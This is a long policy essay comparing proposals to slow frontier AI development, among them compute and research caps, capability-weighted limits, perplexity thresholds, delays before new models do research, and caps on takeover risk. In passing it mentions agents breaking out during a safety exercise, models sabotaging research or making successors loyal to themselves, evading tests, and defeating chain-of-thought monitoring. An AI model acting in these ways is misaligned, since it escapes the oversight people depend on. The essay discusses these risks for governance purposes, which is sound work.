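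Research may take more than the assumed half of all compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers, so research's share was 74%. This excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Cutting the share from 74% to 5% would be a nearly fifteenfold reduction, which growth of 2.6 times a year would undo in 2.8 years.

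The floors do make this growth expensive, because for each extra unit of capability research a company must add 14 units for customers and 5 for safety. If it can't find enough paying customers, it might give the service away to qualify for more research compute. The largest companies would also keep the largest research budgets. By contrast, a fixed cap that is the same for every company restrains only those large enough to reach it, so smaller rivals can catch up. Calero counts this as a drawback for some risks, since it could leave more companies with dangerous capabilities.

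Regulators could make the two approaches work more alike. AI Futures Project would adjust its floors in response to measured capabilities, and Calero's cap could rise on a schedule. Regulators would have to cut the 5% share to less than 0.3% to hold research at 5 units after three years. If they did nothing, the floors would let research grow as fast as companies could buy chips, while a fixed cap would hold it where it was. Governments tend to revise rules slowly, so the fixed cap is the safer default for anyone who wants a lasting slowdown.

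### The compute limits in AI 2040

AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, a month before it proposed the floors. The scenario describes what the group's members think governments should do. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, describes a scenario in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They put the chips in licensed data centers that each side can inspect, and jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They also try to make larger training runs, rather than better methods, the main source of progress, because compute is easier to control than methods.

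According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries in the scenario also limit economic growth to one doubling a year, using cap-and-trade for compute. Kokotajlo suggests that, as a first step, today's policymakers might require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development. That is looser than the August floors, which leave 5% for capability research.

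AI 2040 would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models and what they do in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private. In August, the group limited publication to safety research because an American rule that covered everything would give Chinese companies the methods without requiring anything in return. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see what companies are doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to forbid. Publication may mean that auditors don't have to separate safety research from capability research, but two governments could still disagree about whether to allow the same published experiment.

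AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses another objection, from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls compute that the rules keep out of capability research "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it if the rules collapsed. The floors would create the same danger. If they lapsed after three years in the example above, the company could increase its research compute almost at once from 88 units to 879, which is nearly 18 times what it used before the floors began.

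To deal with the build-up of unused compute, AI 2040 proposes that chips built after the agreement be destroyed if the agreement fails. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or the two would build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The AI Futures Project considers such measures less important for an American slowdown, because it expects one to last a year or so at most if China doesn't join, which leaves less time for unused compute to build up.

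## Limits on capability and on compute weighted by capability

Training caps, research caps and allocation floors all count an operation the same way, whichever model it is used for. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a month to run AI agents on research problems. If it replaces the agents with better ones, it still uses 100 units but may get far more research done. Someone who rents compute to break into corporate networks would gain from a better model in the same way.

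The difference can be large. If an old model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and a new one solves it once in two, and each attempt takes the same compute, the new model finds 25 times as many solutions for the same total compute. If the old model can't solve a problem at all, extra compute doesn't help. OpenAI saw something similar in mathematics. It had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year when an upgraded model began to produce one groundbreaking result after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since OpenAI may also have let the newer model work longer on each problem.

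The amount of compute still matters, however good the model is. Watson notes in *Beyond Compute* (2025) that a developer can run a model hundreds or thousands of times on one problem. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If software can check the answers, the failed attempts use up only compute. A limit on capability alone would therefore miss a company that runs a permitted model on an enormous scale. If the limit were on raw compute instead, a company could switch to a better model without breaching it.

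### Weighting compute by capability

A capability-weighted total takes account of both. It has no settled definition, but one possible form is:

W = Σ w(k) × F

Here F is the compute spent on a model, k is the model's capability score, and w(k) is the weight for that score. The cap is the highest W that a company may reach in a month or a year.

As a made-up example, suppose a company runs three models that score 150, 160 and 170 on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The regulator weights each model's compute by w = 2^((k−160)/5), where k is the model's score. The weight equals 1 at a score of 160 and doubles with every five points. The company then moves 10 units of compute from its weakest model to its strongest.

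| Model's score | Weight | Compute before | Weighted before | Compute after | Weighted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 160 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 170 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | | 100 | 85 | 100 | 122.5 |

The raw total stays at 100, while the weighted total rises by 44%. If the regulator counts only compute on models that score above 165, the count doubles from 10 to 20.

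With a weighted cap of 85, the company could still run its strongest model on 20 units, but that would use 80 weighted units. The remaining 5 would allow 20 units on the weakest model, so the company's raw compute would fall from 100 units to 40. It could avoid the cut by keeping most of its work on weaker models. A weighted cap thus lets companies decide where a strong model is worth the loss of raw compute.

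The same formula covers simpler limits. If w = 1 for every model, W is the raw total. If w is 0 up to a score of 165 and 1 above it, W is the total for the hazardous subset. Setting the cap on that subset to zero forbids any use of a model above 165, which turns the limit on volume into a capability ceiling. A sudden step in the weights gives developers a reason to stop just below it, since use of a model at 164 would not count toward the cap. A smooth curve removes that incentive, but the regulator then has to defend a weight for every score.

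In climate policy, governments similarly convert other greenhouse gases into equivalent tons of carbon dioxide, counting a ton of methane as about 28 tons over a century. Physicists can calculate how much heat each gas traps, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much more dangerous an operation becomes when a model gains five points. Any error in the weights would therefore carry over into the cap.

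The weight also has to compare what models can do per operation, rather than per word. A larger model uses more operations for each word it writes, so part of its advantage disappears when a regulator counts compute. Harm also depends on how a model is used. A strong model has the same weight whether it answers customers' questions or designs its successor, unless the regulator keeps separate totals for the two uses.

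Watson also proposes a weighted measure, but she weights the characteristics of a single model. An assessor rates the model from 0 to 10 on 13 characteristics, multiplies each rating by a fixed percentage and adds the results. Training compute counts for 7%, while emergent capabilities and autonomy count for 11% each. Open publication of the code counts for 9%, so the score combines how capable a model is with how easily it could spread. A regulator could use a score like this as k, though one based only on capability would make the weighted total easier to interpret.

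### Tested scores and forecast scores

For deployment, the regulator can base the weight on a tested score. The company tests the finished model, the regulator looks up the weight for its score, and the company multiplies each month's compute by that weight. The score would need updating if the company gave the model better tools because, as Watson points out, programs that guide a model's reasoning can make it more capable without further training.

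There is no finished model to test during training, so a run's weight has to be based on a forecast. If a company plans a 20-unit run and expects the model to score 170, the run counts as 80 weighted units. If the model then scores 175, its weight is 8 and the run should have counted as 160. The company therefore has a reason to forecast too low. A regulator could correct the total after testing and subtract the difference from the company's limit for the next period, but the model would already exist.

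Developers are fairly good at forecasting test loss, a model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes members of the team that built the OpenAI model of that name as saying that they can predict this loss. Particular skills remain much harder to forecast. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses.

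A regulator must also decide which model's capability sets the weight for a given piece of compute. If a strong agent designs a thousand experiments on tiny networks, the compute used to train those networks could be weighted by their own low capability or by the agent's high capability. The low weight reflects what the company is training, but the experiments are valuable because of the agent's skill.

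Five recent proposals are similar to a weighted cap, but none of them sets one. Pachocki's common limits and the ECI ceiling on research models cap the level of capability. The nine-month rule and Amodei's waiting period only impose a delay. Calero's deployment tax weights volume by capability but doesn't cap it.

### Pachocki's limits on prediction error

Pachocki's proposal of November 22 relies on the part of a model's performance that developers can forecast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a very large predictor on a vast amount of data. He wants companies to compare their progress by how well these predictors perform.

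A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a developer takes text that was not in the training data, notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. L is the loss, also called the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, so a limit of this kind sets a minimum value.

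Pachocki published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Free Press Journal lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
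| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the last row to have new transformative abilities, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is his best argument for the measure, because a fall in prediction error may be a sign of an ability that nobody has thought to test, which a test of hacking skill would not reveal.

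A limit on log-perplexity accounts for better training methods, whether people or AI systems found them, while a training cap does not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the personal view of an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The employee wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure for pacing AI but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

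Developers can also measure loss throughout pretraining, the initial training phase. They could therefore stop a run as it approached the limit, instead of learning after training that the model exceeds it. They would need to choose the test data in advance and keep it out of the training data.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' behavior to become less reliable as models become more aware of being tested. He thinks AI could also produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI will probably speed up safety research too, but he doubts this will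 be enough to keep pace.

The scheme's strictness would depend on where companies set the first limit. If they set it at 0.70, a developer at 0.76 could keep improving its base model (the predictor that pretraining produces) for some time. If they set it at 0.76, that developer would have to stop improving its base model until it met the safety condition.

### What perplexity leaves out

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in his measure. The most serious is that it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, though almost three years separated them. In his view, most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.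 A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The limits would therefore depend heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but does not specify. A test of the finished model could capture the missing gains, but developers would again have to build a model before learning whether the rules allow it. The case for perplexity is stronger now than it would have been in 2024, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

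Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are longer, its model has to predict more text at each step and will tend to have a higher log-perplexity, even if it predicts the text equally well. One solution is to measure log-perplexity per byte of text instead. A model that scores 0.8 per token with four-byte tokens on average and one that scores 0.6 with three-byte tokens on average both score 0.2 per byte.

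Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and way of dividing text. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described as close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He supported OpenAI's disclosure but said that future comparisons might need errors per byte and different test data. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also released perplexity scores.

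Researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This matters more to a customer choosing a model than to a regulator trying to limit dangerous capabilities, since a model can be capable enough to cause harm and still make false statements.

A series of limits on loss would also be hard to space. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a sixth if the minimum is 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to produce larger leaps in intelligence, so companies shouldn't assume that evenly spaced limits carry the same risk at each step.

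### A ceiling on the models that do research

AI Futures Project suggests a narrower limit. Companies could build and sell more capable models but could not use any model above a stated ECI score to do or assist with AI research. If the ceiling were 165, the company in the earlier example could use its models at 150 and 160 for this research, but not the one at 170. The strictest version would ban any use of AI in AI research.

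This ceiling limits how capable a model can be within one use. A company could still run thousands of copies of the model at 160, so the rule limits the capability of each automated researcher but not their number. Pachocki's proposal would instead prevent a company from building a model beyond the agreed limit.

The government could raise the ceiling over time or leave it fixed. AI Futures Project thinks a single country could keep it fixed only if it were fairly high. With a lower ceiling, the country's researchers would fall steadily further behind foreign rivals who were free to use better models. Even with a high ceiling, the government would need to settle on a score and have a reliable way to test models that companies might deliberately make look weaker.

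### Delays before a new model does research

AI Futures Project prefers a rule based on a model's age. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so an auditor would check a date instead of a score. No capability is permanently off limits, since every model eventually becomes old enough. The permitted models also improve as the frontier advances, so the government doesn't have to keep revising a numerical limit.

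The group sees two main safety benefits. The rule would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. Companies would also probably release models publicly before using them to build better ones, which would give outsiders more time to discover what a model can do.

Some uses of new models would need exceptions. A company may want its newest model to watch other agents for misbehavior or help find flaws in its own design. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies could easily exploit them. One alternative is to allow AI-assisted safety research only on the compute that a company must reserve for published safety work.

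Amodei's outline of November 30 includes a shorter delay. Common Dreams reports that he proposed safety tests, outside evaluators and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use powerful new models to build more advanced ones. Anthropic had already voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, whereas the proposed wait would apply to the use of finished models.

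A wait slows development more when the new model would have helped more. Suppose a developer could build the next model in six months with the new model's help, but must use an older, already permitted model during the wait. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the older one, a wait of D months extends the work by D × (1 − 1/s) months, unless the developer finishes before the wait ends.

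| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | No wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6 months | 6.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 7.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 8.7 months | 14.1 months |

The delay is small when new models help only a little, and large when they help a lot. AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development should expect little delay and so have less reason to oppose the rule. The group also projects that the age rule would allow faster progress than its compute floors would at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher ones. It thinks extra time is most valuable at the higher levels, where the risk of moving too fast is greater and AI systems can contribute more to safety research.

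Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called Amodei's proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him, since a 90-day wait can never add more than about three months to each generation of models. But the wait could prevent the most extreme acceleration. If a new model could build its successor in a week and the older model would need ten weeks, the developer would have to take the ten weeks. That would still allow about five generations a year, which is fast if each is much more capable than the last.

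Neither delay limits how much compute a company uses. While waiting, a company could run more copies of the older model and recover some of the lost time. The rules would also have to specify whether further training restarts the delay. If it doesn't, a company could give an old model new abilities without waiting again, but if it does, even a small correction could make a model unavailable for months.

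### A tax that rises with capability

Calero proposes his deployment tax, which is separate from his cap on research compute, to slow job losses. He thinks a more capable model may be more likely to replace workers, while a weaker one tends to help them do their jobs. A flat tax on every token would burden both, so his tax would rise with the model's capability.

Calero doesn't propose rates, but the weights from the earlier example show how this could work. Suppose the government charges $1 for each weighted unit of deployment. The company would pay 25 cents for a unit of compute on its weakest model and $4 for a unit on its strongest. If all its compute in the example served customers, its bill would rise from $85 to $122.50 when it moved 10 units from the weakest model to the strongest.

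Calero isn't certain that stronger models replace more workers, because automation can also create new tasks for people. He would have officials watch the labor market first. If job losses rose with capability, they would introduce the rising tax. If the losses depended on how much AI companies used, whatever its capability, a flat tax would be better. If even highly capable AI didn't replace workers, neither tax would be needed.

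He considers a deployment tax a poor way to prevent catastrophes because he thinks most of the danger comes from more capable models rather than wider use. A tax could slow development indirectly by reducing the revenue that companies invest in research, but officials would have little control over the effect. It would, however, raise money just as automation might be reducing the government's income from wage taxes.

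Calero regards the proposal as more tentative than his research cap for two reasons. Officials may struggle to tell which systems are most capable, and simple measures such as the compute used per query are imperfect. Businesses can also download models with public weights and run them on their own computers. If a task costs $10 on a company's model before tax and $14 on a downloaded model of similar quality, a tax above $4 will send customers to the downloaded one. When downloadable models are good enough to replace workers, a tax on companies' services can do little to stop businesses from replacing them.

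## The case for limiting risk instead of compute or capability

A cap on compute or capability applies equally to every developer, however careful. Suppose two companies want to train equally capable models. One has strong security, close monitoring and a tested plan for shutting a model down, and the other has none of these. A cap would stop both or neither. Many people who worry about AI think the law should stop only the careless company, and that regulators should use compute only to decide which developers to examine.

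### Compute as a reason to look closer

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Compute is only a rough guide to capability. Capability is also an imprecise measure of risk, because risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society could withstand an attack.

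They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that are easy to meet and reverse. A developer can estimate compute before training, so compute is a good basis for deciding who must notify a regulator and run tests. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency measures a contaminant's concentration before deciding whether to do a full risk assessment.

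Setting a compute threshold too low does much less harm if the threshold is a filter for testing than if it is a cap, because some developers run tests they didn't need, whereas a cap prevents anyone from getting the model. The EU's AI Act also lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a training cap uses one of the crudest measures to impose the most burdensome requirement possible.

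*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, similarly calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It cites research finding that, every nine months, better methods contribute as much as a doubling of training compute would. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in mid-2024 would take about a tenth as much by the end of 2026. The article therefore recommends that regulators have a way to update any threshold.

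Hooker (2024) goes further in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many weights.

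That comparison exaggerates the problem, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of weights. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion, so by the six-operations rule Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Still, the smaller model beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which is a serious problem for any fixed compute limit.

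Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves automatically to a chosen percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures into a risk index. This would keep regulators focused on the leading models, but it would not work as a cap because the limit would rise with the frontier. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it only determines who gets inspected, but this argument does not support using the threshold as a ban.

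Heim and Koessler's paper and Hooker's essay date from 2024, when compute thresholds were spreading. Pistillo and colleagues record that Trump has since revoked the executive order that set the American threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that California's governor has vetoed a bill that relied on a similar one. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much, but the later shift to reasoning models made that advice obsolete.

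A trigger's usefulness also depends on what it requires developers to do. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish how they manage risks, including those from models they use internally. But according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that published a report on automated AI research in August 2026, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

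### A limit on risk itself

AI Futures Project, which proposed the allocation floors and the nine-month rule, regards both as substitutes for its preferred system, a cap on the risk that each company creates. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a maximum.

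AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, limiting the risk of AI takeover to an average of roughly 1% per company per month. It assumes that three companies are at the frontier and that, at full speed, they would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. It also assumes that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40% without letting China take the lead.

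The 1% follows if the risk is constant and independent across companies. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and the chance of at least one disaster is then:

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The 75% figure implies about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by more than half. But the 18-month transition assumes no regulation. If the rules stretched it to 30 months, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together create a 60% chance of disaster. To hold the total at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be just under 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore needs a second limit on total risk, because a company could otherwise stay under the monthly limit and still create more risk by taking longer.

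AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk per month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that for each hour a company operates. The group chose 1% because it doubts that a country acting alone could get the risk much lower.

A risk limit rewards anything that makes development safer. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. A compute cap would slow the company's research but let it keep using the model. Under a risk limit, the assessors' estimate of the danger would rise sharply, and the company would have to withdraw the model or find another way to lower the estimate. A risk limit would also give the company a reason to use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, whereas a compute cap would discourage such a design.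 And the company could move quickly while the danger was low and slow down later, when AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

All of this depends on assessors being able to tell a 1% monthly risk of disaster from a 3% one, and experience would teach them little. A company with a 1% monthly risk has an 89% chance of getting through a year without disaster, and one with a 3% risk has a 69% chance. A quiet year is thus weak evidence that the lower estimate was right, and after a disaster it would be too late to reduce the risk. Assessors would have to rely on arguments such as safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends borrowing these from aviation and nuclear power, but engineers in those industries can draw on decades of recorded failures. METR, which has had some of the best access to AI companies of any evaluator, did not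 put a number on the risk in its own report.

Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. Waiting until governments can no longer shut down AI companies is waiting too long. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data center, gives more warning but is harder to agree on.

### Amodei's conditions for building a model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, and that good choices can make it "very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, in which the chance of disaster is fixed. This is part of why he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The essay also sets out five principles for legislation.

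The first would require companies to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release. The second would make testing compulsory and let the government block unsafe models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that state agencies or licensed outside firms would run the tests. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, and companies would have to wait before using new models to help build their successors. Finally, the government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved to match.

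The last principle works like a capability ceiling that a company can raise by improving its safeguards. Suppose the ceiling is the ability to break into well-defended networks on its own. A company whose model could do this would have to show, for example, that thieves couldn't steal the model and that monitors would catch it misbehaving. It could then continue, but a rival with the same model and weaker security could not.

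Under Amodei's outline, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the outline to itself. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei claims competent work and moderate caution are enough without arguing for it. The two camps disagree mainly about whether that claim is true. If careful developers can make powerful AI safe, a limit on risk lets them build it and stops careless ones. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, no safeguard justifies raising the cap, and an honest assessor would have to refuse every company.

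Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at AI Futures Project, doubt that assessors would be able to refuse approval. According to Common Dreams, they argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". AI Futures Project had itself proposed a risk limit about four months earlier, but warned that a badly run one could displace rules that are harder to game.

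### Waiting for a defined danger

The Institute for Progress would not slow AI development yet. It thinks AI companies may be close to automating their research but finds the evidence of faster progress mixed. Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. The institute therefore proposes that officials first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe and irreversible harm, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work.

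Some of these resources would go to running models for customers and building applications, such as tools for biology. The rest would go to making models safer or strengthening society's defenses against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses. This resembles the allocation floors that AI Futures Project proposed, but it would start only after a company crossed the threshold and apply only to the dangerous research. The report says that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

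Like the nine-month rule, a conditional rule should meet less opposition from people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development. Preparing early could also prevent a blunt measure such as a ban on data centers, which the public may demand if a serious accident happens before officials have a plan. Such a ban would block even AI that could help with defense.

But the plan has no thresholds yet. Under the report's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would draft them with advice from companies and outside experts. Even then, crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources. If automation made research five times as fast and officials took six months to decide, companies would by then have made progress that used to take two and a half years. The conditional rule suits a danger that builds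 slowly enough for officials to recognize it, and the two sides disagree about whether this danger will.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report, Fist, Khan and colleagues concede that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They worry, among other things, that governments will regulate badly. They therefore favor steps that would be useful even if the danger never appeared, such as protecting whistleblowers and raising the federal testing office's budget to at least $84 million a year.

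### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose any deliberate slowdown, and their economic argument is that delay also harms people. Amodei himself writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease "that was cured just a few years after his death". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay would let people die who would otherwise have been cured that year. The argument is weaker against plans that keep existing models in use, and it leaves out the chance that speed leads to catastrophe.

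Trump's objection is strategic. As InfoCom reports, he argues for lighter rules on the ground that China could otherwise catch up.

Others think companies will restrain themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that they have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police when the stakes are high". It gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic's own tests showed was dangerously good at finding software flaws. Although no law required it, the company limited access to a small group of partners so that they could strengthen their defenses. The article adds that lawsuits will punish companies that cause harm and show others which practices to avoid.

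This approach suits dangers that a company notices in time and could pay for. OpenAI had the same incentives in July, and its agents still broke out during a safety exercise. A lawsuit can compensate a hacked company but not the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no working courts. Restraint by one company also does little if its rivals continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic has now paused its own general releases.

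A related proposal is to regulate how people use AI and leave its development unregulated. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper warns that such rules can burden the economy more than rules for developers do. A hospital, a bank and a school might each have to prove that they use the same model properly, when its developer could have done most of the testing once. Rules for users would also not have covered the July attack, because it involved no customer.

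Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, distrusts the regulator more than the companies. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. His worry applies to every plan that relies on official judgment, and supporters of caps share it.

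### Pressure on assessors and pressure on numbers

Supporters of caps argue that a number is harder to manipulate than an assessor's opinion. AI Futures Project prefers limiting risk but accepts this point. A company could bribe officials under either system, but AI Futures Project thinks corruption is easier to catch under a compute limit because the rule is "more black-and-white". If a company used twice its allowance, somebody must have falsified or ignored a record, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor was biased for putting a company's risk at 0.9% when it should be 2%.

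Even with several assessors, the choice of a single one can decide whether a company must stop. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%. Their unweighted average is 2%, and the company must stop. If officials replace the most worried assessor with one who says 0.5%, the average falls to 0.5% and the company can continue. Using the median would reduce the effect of such a replacement, but it would also ignore the one assessor who may have seen something the others missed.

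The companies would apply pressure. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's outline calls for the opposite on both points.

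Governments can misuse discretion as well. After forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the Trump administration said in June that the model could return once the company blocked a way of bypassing its safeguards. *AI #173*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, called this impossible because a model good at writing secure code can also attack insecure code. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes drug-style approval for AI, complained that the industry had "no clear and public standard" for what made a model safe. With a published limit, Anthropic would at least have known in advance whether it could release the model.

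But somebody has to choose the number, and that choice can favor a company too. If one developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its rivals plan runs of 10²⁶, a cap of 2 × 10²⁶ formally applies to everyone but stops only the leader. Most proposals also have exceptions that require judgment, such as MIRI's exemptions for safe applications and Calero's larger allowances for companies with good safety cases. A rule based on a number can still be repealed, as the American threshold was.

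Writing a numerical risk limit into law therefore mainly protects against officials quietly helping or punishing a particular company, because they would have to change the rule in public or leave evidence that they ignored it. It doesn't help if the limit was wrong from the start. To address this, AI Futures Project proposes starting with rules that auditors can check against records and introducing the risk limit later, after the government has found assessors it can trust.

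## Whether one cap is enough

Governments that choose limits that auditors can check against records still have to decide how many to set. A company that reaches a cap can often make its AI more powerful by increasing something the cap doesn't cover. For each of five caps, the table shows how a company could still do this and which second cap would do most to prevent it.

| Cap on | What it limits | What a company can still increase | Most useful second cap |
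|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The operations that go into any one model | The efficiency of its methods, and the use of finished models | Research compute, or deployment if heavy use is the main worry |
| Research compute | Experiments, data generation and training runs combined | The size of a single run, at the expense of experiments | Training compute |
| Capability | How well any one model scores | The number of copies and how long each one works | Raw deployment |
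| Raw deployment | The total operations spent on running models | The capability of those models | Capability |
| Weighted deployment | Use and capability combined | The capability of a model that it uses on a small scale | Capability |

A company under both a training cap and a research cap can still adopt methods from published papers or from rivals, and Calero thinks this might call for a further cap on the whole field's research. Neither kind of deployment cap stops a company from building a very capable model and leaving it unused on a server, where thieves could reach it.

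### Better methods under a training cap

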